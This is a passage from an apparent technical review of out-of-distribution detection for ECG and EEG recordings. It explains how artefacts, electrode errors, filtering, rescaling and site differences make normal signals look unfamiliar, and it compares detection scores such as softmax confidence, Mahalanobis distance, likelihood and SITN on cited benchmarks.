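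Researchers can also report how well experts do on the same test as the algorithm. *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care* calculated the sensitivity and specificity of individual experts alongside those of a seizure-detection algorithm. A detector that agrees with the consensus 80% of the time looks poor if the target is 100%, but quite good if the typical expert agrees 75% of the time.

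Graded labels keep information that a majority vote discards. If five of eight experts call a waveform a discharge, its label is 0.625 instead of "yes". Jing and colleagues (2020) argue that much of the disagreement they found comes from forcing experts to answer yes or no. A model trained on graded labels can learn which waveforms are borderline, and a tester can report errors on clear and borderline cases separately. The main drawback is that several experts must read every recording. Doctors who need a yes-or-no answer still need a threshold, but a hospital can set it once by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm, instead of using whatever threshold the labelers applied.

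## How do noise and changed recording conditions make a normal signal look unfamiliar?

Even when specialists agree that a patient is healthy, the patient's recording may not resemble the healthy recordings in a detector's training data. The signal reflects the activity of the heart or brain, but also whatever the body, electrodes and equipment added or removed. An OOD detector has only this signal, so it often can't distinguish a change in the organ from a change in the recording conditions. Most changes in recording conditions are covariate shifts, because they alter the signal but not the correct diagnosis.

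### From the body to the electrode

Breathing and movement can make an ECG trace drift slowly up and down, which is called baseline wander. Garus, Pabian and colleagues (2021), in *Electrocardiogram Quality Assessment with Autoencoder*, list electrical charge on the electrodes as another cause. They note that baseline wander doesn't necessarily mean a bad recording, since a filter can usually remove it. Before filtering, it can raise or lower a normal ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave. Doctors look for that change as a sign of a heart attack or poor blood supply. In an EEG, sweat and slow head movements produce slow waves that can resemble those from injured brain tissue.

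Muscles produce their own electrical signals, which make the baseline of an ECG ragged and can hide the small P waves. Missing P waves are one sign of atrial fibrillation, so a shivering patient with a normal rhythm may appear to have it. Software can also count fast noise as extra heartbeats, which, as Garus and colleagues point out, leads to false alarms for a racing heart. On an EEG, short bursts of muscle activity from the jaw or forehead can look like epileptiform discharges. In the paralysis study of intensive-care patients, however, muscle activity mostly hid real discharges.

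A dry or loose electrode adds slow, random swings in voltage, and a sudden shift in contact adds a spike. In a single EEG channel, such a spike can look like a discharge from a small area of the brain. If an ECG electrode comes off, the trace goes flat, and software may report that the heart has stopped.

A misplaced electrode is harder to notice because the recording can be free of noise. Three of the standard ECG leads measure voltage differences between limbs: lead I is the left arm minus the right arm, lead II is the left leg minus the right arm, and lead III is the left leg minus the left arm. If a nurse swaps the two arm electrodes, lead I turns upside down and leads II and III trade places. These leads then resemble those of a patient with dextrocardia, a rare condition in which the heart lies on the right side of the chest.

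A simple arithmetic check won't catch swapped arm electrodes. Any two of limb leads I, II and III determine the third, a rule that *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) describes as Einthoven's law. Lead II always equals lead I plus lead III. The swap reverses the sign of lead I and exchanges leads II and III, so the new leads still satisfy the rule: −I + II = III. Chest electrodes placed too high cause subtler changes, which can suggest an old heart attack.

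### From the electrode to the file

Nearby wiring adds a hum at the mains frequency, which is 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. The hum thickens the trace into a fuzzy band. It doesn't closely resemble any disease, but it can hide P waves or a faint EEG. A notch filter, which cuts out a narrow band of frequencies, removes the hum if it is set to the local mains frequency.

Filters remove part of the signal along with the noise. A high-pass filter removes slow changes such as baseline wander, but too strong a setting can also distort a normal ST segment, making it look like a sign of poor blood supply to the heart. A low-pass filter removes fast changes, which makes the QRS complex lower and rounder. On an EEG, it can smooth muscle spikes until they look more like brain activity. Chen and colleagues warn that ECG models may learn cues from the device, the filter or the institution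 instead of the disease. If one manufacturer's filter has shaped every normal ECG in the training data, a normal ECG from another manufacturer's machine may get a high OOD score.

The sampling rate matters most when software gets it wrong, because a normal rhythm can then look abnormal. A healthy adult who is awake with closed eyes usually has a rhythm of about 10 Hz at the back of the head. Suppose a device records this at 200 Hz but the model processes the file as if it were sampled at 100 Hz. One second of the recording holds 10 cycles and 200 samples. The model treats those samples as two seconds, so the rhythm appears to be 5 Hz even though every voltage in the file is correct. In an awake adult, a main rhythm of 5 Hz suggests a widespread disturbance of brain function.

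Bomatter and Gouk made an equivalent change to their EEG windows, which brought the classifier's accuracy close to chance. In an ECG, the same mistake would make a heart rate of 80 beats per minute appear to be 40 and a normal 90 ms QRS complex appear to last 180 ms, suggesting both a slow heart rate and bundle branch block.

A normal heartbeat can also look unfamiliar when software cuts out each beat as a fixed number of samples. Chen and colleagues note that this stretches or compresses the waveform when datasets have different sampling rates. A cut of 650 samples covers 1.3 seconds at 500 Hz, enough to include part of the next beat, but only 0.65 seconds at 1,000 Hz.

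For EEG, the choice of reference also changes the traces. Suppose three channels read 30, 50 and 10 microvolts (µV) when the reference is a quiet point on the body. If the reference is instead the average of the three electrodes, they read 0, 20 and −20 µV. If the reference electrode picks up a discharge, the discharge appears in every channel, so activity from one small area can seem to come from the whole brain.

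Software cannot always undo the choice of how an EEG is stored. One common layout stores 18 voltage differences between pairs of electrodes. *RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, 2026) proves that the voltages at the 19 electrodes cannot be recovered from these differences, so a model that needs the separate voltages cannot use the file.

The last problem is missing channels. Software often fills a missing channel with zeros, which makes it look flat. A flat EEG channel can also be a sign that the brain beneath it is injured or that a layer of blood is weakening the signal.

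### How one bad second affects a whole window

Signals from different patients and machines differ in size, so many models first rescale each window by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This rescaling makes the models sensitive to any large artefact in the window, even one far from the beats that matter.

When an ECG is rescaled by its standard deviation, a brief artefact can make the clean part of the recording look unfamiliar too. Suppose the beats in a ten-second window have a standard deviation of 0.2 mV, and an artefact with a standard deviation of 2 mV replaces one second of them. If both have a mean of zero, the variance of the whole window is 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 2² = 0.436, so its standard deviation is about 0.66 mV. Rescaling then divides the beats by 0.66 instead of 0.2, which shrinks them to 30% of their usual size. A clinician who saw only the rescaled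 beats might suspect fluid around the heart, which can make an ECG's voltage unusually low.

Mohammadi and Zarei found the same effect when they tested seizure detectors on EEGs with simulated poor contact. If the noise is independent of the EEG, rescaling multiplies the EEG by

g = 1 / √(1 + σₙ²/σₛ²),

where σₙ is the standard deviation of the noise and σₛ that of the EEG. They added slow noise that peaked at 50, 100 or 200 µV. For a detector called SeizureTransformer, the median g on twelve recordings was 0.74, 0.49 and 0.27. A seizure that reached the network at 27% of its usual size was easy to miss, and at 200 µV the detector's sensitivity fell from 0.57 to 0.06. False alarms also fell, to 4% of their usual rate, so hospital staff would notice only that the monitor had become quieter.

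SeizureTransformer rescales the signal before filtering it, so the noise increases the divisor before the filter removes it. Filtering first doesn't necessarily solve the problem. EEGNet, a much smaller network, filters first, but its median g at 200 µV was only 0.15. Enough noise probably remained to shrink the EEG because the filter keeps frequencies above 0.5 Hz and the added noise extended to about 1 Hz.

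Contact noise can also do harm without rescaling. A third detector, EventNet, takes the raw voltages, and its sensitivity still fell from 0.64 to 0.24.

### How much do classifiers lose?

Many ECG experiments use the same noise recordings, made for a 1984 stress test of arrhythmia detectors and now part of the MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database. The recordings include about 30 minutes each of baseline wander, electrode movement and motion artefact. Researchers can add these to a clean ECG at any strength, so they know the correct diagnosis and exactly what changed. The electrode movement and motion artefact recordings also contain some baseline wander, which was almost impossible to avoid.

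The database also contains ECGs from two people with noise already added. Each recording starts with five clean minutes, then alternates between two noisy minutes and two clean ones. The signal-to-noise ratio ranges from 24 decibels (dB), where the heart's signal has about 250 times the power of the noise, to −6 dB, where the noise has four times the power of the signal.

In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) used the noise recordings to measure how much a classifier depends on the noise in its training data. They took ECGs from 2,678 people, of whom 918 had normal ECGs, 976 had AF and 784 had a lowered ST segment. They filtered the ECGs, then added noise so that the heart's signal had about three to ten times the power of the combined noise (5 to 10 dB). They turned each ECG into one of two kinds of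 image and retrained the last layer of an image-recognition network to tell the three groups apart.

The researchers scored the network by F1, which combines sensitivity with precision (the share of positive answers that are right) and runs from 0 to 1. When the network was trained and tested on clean ECGs, F1 was 0.79 for images of the ECG's frequencies over time and 0.70 for images based on the shape of the waveform. When it was trained and tested on ECGs with all three types of noise, the scores were 0.77 and 0.65. When it was trained on clean ECGs and tested on noisy ones, the scores fell by about 0.1 and nearly 0.2, respectively.

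The network did almost as well on noisy ECGs once it had trained on them, so most of that drop must come from unfamiliarity rather than from information destroyed by the noise. The drop was largest for normal ECGs, which makes sense if noise can hide P waves or shift the ST segment. Baseline wander alone caused a drop of less than 0.04, partly because it has little effect on the shape-based images. This network used images of a single lead, so the exact figures may not apply to networks that take waveforms directly as input.

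Mohammadi and Zarei tested a wider range of changes on four seizure detectors. The table shows how F1 changed on EEGs from 43 patients at one US hospital, none of whom were in the detectors' training data.

| Change to the recording | SeizureTransformer | EEGNet | EEGWaveNet | EventNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (F1 on original EEGs) | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Contact noise, 200 µV | −0.52 | −0.52 | −0.07 | −0.33 |
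| Broadband noise as strong as the EEG | −0.11 | −0.47 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| Regular slow drift, 50 µV | +0.05 | 0.00 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Mains hum as strong as the EEG | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| Extra filter keeping 1–40 Hz | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Two electrodes lost at the back of the head | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Frequencies above 25 Hz lost through low sampling rate | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

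Much of the pattern comes from how each detector prepares the signal. Slow drift harmed only EEGWaveNet, which has no high-pass filter. EventNet has neither a notch filter nor a low-pass filter, and mains hum harmed it more than the other detectors. EEGWaveNet's small losses don't prove that it is robust, because its F1 was already low.

The same filter can help one detector and harm another. On EEGs from Siena, an Italian collection, adding a filter that kept frequencies from 0.5 to 40 Hz raised EventNet's F1 from 0.46 to 0.61 and reduced its false alarms by 41%. Adding the same filter to EEGNet, which already filters its input, lowered its F1 by 0.08.

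Noise can also increase false alarms instead of suppressing detections. On the Siena recordings, EventNet normally raised 7 false alarms a day. Broadband noise with about a third of the EEG's power increased that to roughly 120, or 17 times as many. The researchers simulated the noise in all these tests and chose its strength, so a hospital can't use the results to estimate how often to expect such failures.

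A classifier's uncertainty often doesn't show that its answers have become unreliable. Mohammadi and Zarei randomly switched off parts of two of the networks and counted how often the answer changed. Under contact noise, the answers became slightly more consistent even as the networks missed nearly every seizure. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift* (2021) tested five ways of estimating uncertainty on three kinds of task and found that widely used ones were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence didn't match actual accuracy.

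Ordinary processing choices can change a model's prediction even when nothing is wrong with the recording. In *Same Brain, Different Prediction*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined seven decisions that EEG researchers routinely make, including which reference to use, where to set the filter cut-offs and whether to repair bad channels. With two common options for each, there are 128 combinations. They trained a network on EEGs processed in one way, then tested it on held-out EEGs processed in all 128 ways.

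Changing the processing altered an average of 42% of the network's answers when it had to identify which of four movements a person was imagining. The figure was 10% for sleep stages and 3% to 4% for responses to a stimulus. The network was right only 38% of the time on the imagined-movement task, where guessing would give 25%, so the 42% is less alarming than it sounds. Sleep staging is closer to clinical use, and 10% of the answers changed there even though the network was right 86% of the time.

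### What happens to the scores of healthy recordings

Han, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*, built a score that directly measures how unfamiliar a window looks, which a classifier's errors don't. They trained a network on ECG leads that human annotators had labelled clean. To score a window, their software adds artificial noise to an image of its frequencies over time, and the network tries to restore the original image. The network restores clean ECGs closely but tends to make anything else look more like a clean ECG, which leaves a larger error.

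Errors were smallest for clean ECGs from people with normal hearts, larger for clean but abnormal ECGs, and largest for noisy ECGs. A score meant to measure noise therefore also rises with disease, and a threshold strict enough to catch mild noise will also flag some clean recordings from sick patients.

The errors were also larger for the limb leads than for the chest leads, so a single threshold for all leads would flag limb leads more often, even if the patient was just as healthy and the recording just as clean.

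Averaging the error over ten seconds reduced the effect of short artefacts on this score. In one window with a brief burst of noise, the mean squared error in the affected part was about 2.7 times the error for the whole window. Averaging can hide a second of noise in this way, but rescaling spreads its effect to the other nine seconds. Which happens depends on the detector's design.

The designer's choices also determine which kinds of noise can affect the score. Han and colleagues left out frequencies below 0.5 Hz, where most baseline wander lies, and their score barely distinguished ECGs with baseline wander from clean ones.

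Mild noise causes a different problem, because slightly noisy recordings can be hard to separate from clean ones. Dua, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Detection of Noisy Electrocardiogram Signals without Explicit Noise Labels*, trained a network on clean ECGs and compared how it represented ECGs of three quality grades. Unreadable ECGs lay far from the clean ones, but slightly noisy ECGs lay close to them. A threshold that flags most of the slightly noisy ECGs will therefore also flag many clean ones.

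### Changes in the patient and the setting

The organ's own signal also changes with what a person is doing. At rest, a ten-second ECG might contain 12 beats. During hard exercise it might contain 25, with each T wave running into the next P wave and the ST segment sloping upwards. That ECG would be worrying in someone lying still but is ordinary on a treadmill. Likewise, large slow waves on an EEG are normal in deep sleep but a sign of illness in an alert adult. If the training data came only from people who were resting and awake, normal recordings made during exercise or sleep are OOD.

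Posture and drugs have smaller effects. Turning onto one side moves the heart relative to the electrodes, which changes the height of the QRS complex and can invert a T wave. The heart drug digoxin can lower the ST segment at an ordinary dose, and sedatives called benzodiazepines add fast activity to the EEG. The signal alone often doesn't show whether posture, a drug or a disease caused the change.

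Age and sex also affect normal signals. In *Assessing the robustness of deep learning based brain age prediction models*, Tveitstøl, Tveter and colleagues found that neural networks' age estimates from EEGs correlated strongly with true age, even on unfamiliar datasets, provided these covered a broad range of ages. *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation* reports that models could identify the sex of children and adolescents from EEG alone, and suggests that thinner skulls may give females larger EEG signals on average. A detector trained mostly on one age group or sex may therefore give higher OOD scores to healthy people from another.

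Switching from hospital equipment to a wearable combines many of these changes. A wearable usually has fewer electrodes, often dry ones in different places, and the person wearing it moves. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) uses EEG from electrodes worn in or around the ear as its example of an extreme shift, because the signal, channels and setup all differ from those in the models' training data.

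Nobody is also present to notice a loose electrode during a home recording. Garus and colleagues point out that most of a 24-hour home recording may turn out to be useless. The typical loss is probably much smaller. In SAFER, about 8% of the handheld ECGs that both cardiologists labelled were of low quality, although the share among all participants could differ.

### Why a threshold from one hospital may not work at another

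A threshold keeps the same false positive rate only if the distribution of scores for ordinary windows stays the same. Suppose these scores follow a bell curve at hospital A, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 14.65 flags 1% of ordinary windows. Hospital B has slightly noisier equipment, which raises the mean to 12, and the same threshold flags 9%. At hospital C the mean is 9 and the threshold flags only 0.2%, but if C's equipment also lowers the scores of recordings that the detector should catch, it will miss more of them.

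The mean can also change within one hospital. If hospital A replaces its machines and the mean jumps to 12, the share of flagged windows rises from 1% to 9% in a day, and staff can trace the jump to the new machines. If the mean instead rises by 0.1 a month, the share is only 1.1% after the first month but reaches 4% after a year, without a noticeable jump in any single month.

Regularly resetting the threshold keeps the false positive rate at 1% but can hide the drift. After a year the threshold would be 15.85, and the detector would no longer flag a window with a score of 15. Resetting is reasonable if the scores drifted because the patients are older, but harmful if the electrodes are wearing out.

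Both kinds of change can also occur within a single recording. Electrode gel dries over hours, and a sensor can fail suddenly. Han and colleagues scored the quality of one person's ECG through a night of sleep. After about 8.6 hours the score dropped and stayed low because the recording no longer captured the heart's activity properly.

Mohammadi and Zarei's results show how much the false-alarm rate can vary at a fixed threshold, although they measured seizure alarms, not OOD flags. They trained EEGNet on recordings from one US hospital and kept its threshold the same throughout. It raised 28 false alarms a day on new patients from that hospital, 7 a day on the Siena recordings and 74 a day on a collection of children's EEGs. Patients, equipment and channel layout all changed together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the differences.

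Before testing their noise detector on a second hospital dataset, Dua and colleagues retrained its network on clean ECGs from that dataset, using between 20% and 100% of those available. A hospital that wants to do the same must first collect recordings on its own equipment and have someone confirm that they are clean.

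## Why do standard detection scores fail on medical signals?

A detector has to reduce the thousands of numbers in a window of signal to one OOD score. The standard scores measure things that often accompany unfamiliar data, such as an unsure classifier or a poor reconstruction, but they don't directly measure whether the window came from the same source as the training data. They fail when a familiar window shows these signs or an unfamiliar one doesn't.

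### Classifier confidence

The cheapest scores come from the diagnostic classifier itself. If z₁ to z_K are its raw scores for K labels, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is

MSP(x) = max_k [exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)].

The detector flags a window if this top probability is low. MSP measures how clearly one known label beats the others.

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 94%, and so do 14, 11 and 10, although the second window matched all three labels far more strongly. The energy score keeps this information:

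E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The energy is −4.1 for the first window and −14.1 for the second, and a higher energy counts as more unfamiliar. Energy therefore measures how strongly a window triggers the features the classifier uses to recognise its known labels, and a large artefact can trigger them too.

Li and colleagues argue that these scores do not distinguish uncertainty about which known label is right from uncertainty about whether the input belongs with the training data. A photograph of several objects may fit several labels, so a classifier should be unsure which to choose even if the training data contains many such photographs. In their tests, confidence-based scores separated photographs like these from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

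Classifiers also often assign high confidence to inputs from classes they weren't trained on. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, a detector using maximum softmax probability (MSP) accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones on average, across 14 networks and three collections of unfamiliar images.

Medical signals contain many familiar but ambiguous windows, such as EEG waveforms that specialists disagree about. A confidence-based detector may flag these windows as unfamiliar, no matter how many similar ones were in the training data.

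### Distance in feature space

Before it computes raw scores, a classifier summarises each window as a list of features, h(x). A second family of scores measures how far these features lie from those of the training data. The best-known is the Mahalanobis distance:

D²(x) = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature list for class c and Σ describes how the features vary together within a class. If the features are uncorrelated, D² is simply the number of standard deviations between each feature and its class average, squared and added up.

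A detection score based on a classifier's features fails if the classifier never learned a feature that distinguishes the new input from its training data. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537. Similarly, a heartbeat classifier that relies only on QRS width has no feature that would show a missing P wave.

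Irrelevant features are a separate problem. Suppose a network has 100 uncorrelated, normally distributed features. For familiar windows, D² averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If an unfamiliar window is 4 standard deviations from the mean in one feature and ordinary in the rest, its D² is about 115, only slightly more than one standard deviation above average. Using only the relevant feature would give a score of 16, compared with an average of 1 for familiar windows, but the designer doesn't know in advance which feature that will be.

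Li and colleagues measured the size of this effect by using the unfamiliar images themselves to choose the most useful feature directions. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

They also tested several common remedies:

- Training the classifier to be unsure about a set of outliers improved detection of most unseen classes, but reduced its accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. That would be a poor trade for a hospital with slightly noisy equipment.
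- Adding an "unknown" label worked only when the unknown examples in training resembled the later ones.
- Measuring disagreement between plausible versions of a network became less useful with more training data. The versions converge, but an unfamiliar input stays just as unfamiliar.
- Larger networks trained on more varied data did better, though even the largest one tested, trained on internet-scale data, had features that left an error of over 5% on a difficult collection.

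These results show that classifier-based scores aren't guaranteed to detect out-of-distribution inputs, because ordinary training doesn't require a classifier to learn the features that distinguish those inputs. The scores can still work if training on varied data happens to produce useful features, or if a shift happens to affect features the classifier has already learned.

### Reconstruction error

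An autoencoder is a network that compresses a window into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. If the rebuilt window is x̂, the score is the mean squared error over the window's n values:

R(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)².

An autoencoder's reconstruction error measures only how well the network can compress and restore a window of the recording. Designers expect a network trained on familiar recordings to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, but it may also restore windows that are nothing like its training data.

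*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for linear autoencoders. Training fits a line, plane or other flat surface to the data, and the autoencoder rebuilds every point on that surface perfectly, however far the point lies from the data.

Suppose an autoencoder stores each heartbeat as a single number, the height of one standard beat shape. In training, the heights range from 0.8 to 1.2 mV. A 10 mV beat of the same shape has zero reconstruction error. So does a flat line from a disconnected electrode, because it is the standard shape with height zero. A healthy beat with a little muscle noise has a positive error, so the detector ranks it as less familiar than the flat line.

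Practical autoencoders are not linear, but many use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Outside the range of the training data, these units may stop switching on or off, making the network behave like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, then searched for an abnormal image that it would reconstruct well. They found one that resembled none of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any normal image was 8.47. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a mixture of the two almost perfectly.

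Finding these images took a deliberate search, and the problem did not appear with every choice of digits or every training run. Reconstruction can also work on medical signals. In the ECG noise score that Han and colleagues built, noisy recordings got larger errors than clean ones. But success on the anomalies available for testing doesn't rule out that the model reconstructs other anomalies well.

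### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the training data without using diagnostic labels. Many such models can estimate the probability density p(x) at any window x, and the natural OOD score is −log p(x). This score can miss unusual windows, because a window can have a very high density and still be of a kind that almost never occurs.

Take a signal made of 1,000 independent values, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its log-density is

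log p(x) = −500 log(2π) − ½ Σ_i x_i².

The signal's squared length, Σx_i², averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45. A signal with a squared length of 500 is 11 standard deviations below that average, so in practice it would never occur. But its log-density is 250 higher than a typical signal's, so a likelihood-based detector would rate it as far more normal.

Both statements are true because density is probability per unit of volume. In 1,000 dimensions, there is far more volume at a squared length near 1,000 than near 500, so almost all signals fall near 1,000 despite the lower density there. A flat signal, in which every value is zero, has the highest density.

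Filtering can produce signals like the one in this example. Suppose the 1,000 values are the strengths of different frequency components, rescaled so that each varies equally. A filter that removes half the components leaves a squared length of about 500, so the signal's likelihood goes up even though half its content is missing.

Researchers disagree about how much of the failure in real models this explains. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) cites one group that blames errors in the models' density estimates, and others who think that low-level details shared by many kinds of data dominate the likelihood. The example shows that the failure can occur even with a perfect model, but these other causes may add to it.

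Li and colleagues object more generally that, by Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and a generative model of the training data supplies only the denominator. The density also depends on how the designer stores the signal. Taking the logarithm of every value in a positive signal loses no information and leaves the ratio unchanged, but it can change which of two windows has the higher density.

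A better model of the training data can be a worse detector, as a simple example shows. Familiar values come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the familiar values scores each value by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model centred far to the left of 0 fits the familiar data very poorly, but it ranks larger values as less familiar and so reaches an AUROC of 0.921.

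### Typicality and Signal in the Noise

Typicality tests try to repair the likelihood by flagging windows whose density is too high as well as too low:

T(x) = |−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p(x) on familiar data. This catches the signal with a squared length of 500, and the flat one.

A test that checks whether a signal's density is typical misses a signal of 1,000 values that all equal 1. Its squared length is exactly 1,000, so its density is typical. But its average is 1, which is 32 standard deviations from zero, while random signals have averages within about 0.03 of zero. A flat signal at zero has a typical average but an extremely untypical length. Li and colleagues use this kind of example to argue that typicality depends on which property the designer checks.

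Signal in the Noise (SITN), the method that Bomatter and colleagues introduced, uses a continuous normalising flow, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic data through a series of small, reversible steps. Running the steps backwards turns any window into a corresponding noise signal. If the window is familiar and the model is good, the values in that signal should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. SITN checks both their independence and their distribution. A two-second EEG window has 3,800 values, which is enough to test a single window.

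The Anderson–Darling statistic tests whether the values follow a bell curve. It sorts the D values from smallest, z₍₁₎, to largest, z₍D₎, and compares them with the normal distribution function Φ:

A = −D − Σ_i [(2i − 1)/D] [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))].

SITN then looks for patterns in how the values are arranged. It measures the noise signal's power at each frequency and divides the standard deviation of these powers by their mean. The result is about 1 for patternless noise and higher for a repeating pattern.

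These tests can catch signals that pass both of the earlier checks. For example, a signal of 1,000 values that alternates between +1 and −1 passes those checks because its squared length is 1,000 and its average is zero. But it contains only two distinct values, so their distribution is far from a bell curve, and all its power is at one frequency, which gives a ratio of about 32 instead of 1.

SITN ranks each of the two results among familiar windows and uses the higher rank as the OOD score, so a window needs to fail only one test to look unfamiliar. The designer sets the threshold on a separate set of familiar windows.

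Bomatter and colleagues prove that the false positive rate stays near its target, but the guarantee is loose. With 10,000 familiar windows and a target of 1%, the upper bound from their formula is about 11%, at 95% confidence. The proof also assumes that the windows are independent, which windows from the same patient are not. It further assumes that later recordings come from the same distribution, which is no longer true once a hospital replaces its machines.

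With a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, SITN detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.105 for likelihood. Celebrity faces were much harder to detect, and SITN scored 0.671 on them, compared with 0.421 for typicality. SITN also wrongly flagged some familiar photographs with large areas of constant colour, because the flow failed to turn those areas into proper noise. Flat EEG channels might cause the same problem.

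### The EEG benchmark

In August 2026, Bomatter and Gouk tested all of these approaches except reconstruction error on EEG. Their main dataset, TUAB, comes from Temple University Hospital and contains EEGs from more than 2,300 people, which neurologists labelled normal or abnormal. They split the data by person, so no one appeared in both training and testing. They filtered the EEGs to 1–50 Hz and used the average of the 19 channels as the reference.

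They trained a convolutional classifier to tell normal from abnormal windows, and a flow on the same windows without labels. Unaltered test windows served as ID data and altered copies of the same windows as OOD data. This pairing means that any difference in scores must come from the alteration and not from a difference between patients. There were five kinds of alteration, each with three versions:

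- resampling to a higher rate than the 100 Hz the model expected, which smooths the signal;
- shuffling 10%, 50% or all of the channels, as if someone had plugged electrodes into the wrong sockets;
- changing the reference to the electrode at the top of the head (Cz), to the average of two electrodes at the sides (T7 and T8), or to differences between neighbouring electrodes (bipolar);
- removing more of the low frequencies with a high-pass filter;
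- removing more of the high frequencies with a low-pass filter.

The table gives the AUROC for each version. A flow calculates a window's likelihood from two components. DoSE (density of states estimation) measures how common the values of the likelihood and both components are among familiar windows.

| Alteration | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
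| Resampled to 125 Hz | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.369 | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.947 |
| Resampled to 150 Hz | 0.457 | 0.479 | 0.594 | 0.275 | 0.646 | 0.647 | 0.981 |
| Resampled to 200 Hz | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.654 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
| 10% of channels shuffled | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.583 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| 50% of channels shuffled | 0.553 | 0.431 | 0.741 | 0.793 | 0.682 | 0.711 | 0.924 |
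| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Cz reference | 0.517 | 0.435 | 0.851 | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| T7 and T8 reference | 0.587 | 0.513 | 0.794 | 0.927 | 0.896 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| Bipolar | 0.752 | 0.621 | 0.786 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.962 | 0.996 |
| High-pass at 2 Hz | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.348 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| High-pass at 4 Hz | 0.531 | 0.603 | 0.321 | 0.445 | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.749 |
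| High-pass at 8 Hz | 0.446 | 0.684 | 0.285 | 0.367 | 0.546 | 0.544 | 0.872 |
| Low-pass at 45 Hz | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Low-pass at 30 Hz | 0.500 | 0.511 | 0.506 | 0.246 | 0.649 | 0.644 | 0.986 |
| Low-pass at 15 Hz | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

The classifier's confidence (MSP) was nearly useless, scoring between 0.44 and 0.59 in 13 of the 15 conditions. Two refinements of confidence scores did little better. ODIN, which softens the probabilities and slightly adjusts the input, stayed within 0.01 of MSP. ASH, which prunes the network's internal activity before computing energy, ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. Both used settings published for images, because tuning them would have required OOD examples.

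Even the direction of the error could not be predicted from one classifier to another. Bomatter and Gouk repeated the tests with a dementia classifier on CAUEEG, a Korean collection of EEGs from 1,122 people. Switching to a bipolar layout lowered the TUAB classifier's confidence enough for MSP to reach 0.752, but the same switch gave 0.426 on CAUEEG, which means that confidence tended to rise.

The Mahalanobis distance detected shuffled channels and changed references, but it gave high-pass filtered windows lower outlier scores than the originals, with an AUROC as low as 0.153 on CAUEEG. Removing slow activity may have made the windows less varied and so moved their features closer to the class averages.

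The likelihood results fit the worked example well. AUROC was below 0.5 in all nine conditions that resampled or filtered the signal, which made it smoother or removed part of its content. At the strongest low-pass setting it was 0.016, so a heavily smoothed window had a higher likelihood than an unaltered one in about 98% of random pairings. The likelihood worked as a detection score for shuffled channels and changed references, which rearrange the signal without simplifying it. Among the unaltered windows, those with completely flat channels had the highest likelihoods.

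Typicality corrected the worst of these errors, reaching 0.975 on the most heavily smoothed windows, but it was close to chance on mild changes. This is probably because likelihood varies widely among ordinary EEG windows, so a filtered window's likelihood can rise noticeably and still be within the normal range.

### How good is Signal in the Noise?

SITN had the highest AUROC in every TUAB condition, but Bomatter and Gouk helped devise it and chose the alterations, so an independent test would be more convincing. On CAUEEG, DoSE scored slightly higher than SITN for all three reference changes, for the two stronger channel shuffles and for the strongest low-pass filter.

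Some of the near-perfect scores also came from easy tasks. With an average reference, the 19 channels add up to zero at every instant, but not with any of the three replacement references. A program that adds up the channels should therefore detect all three changes without a neural network. Shuffling the channels keeps the sum at zero, which may be one reason the shuffling was harder to detect.

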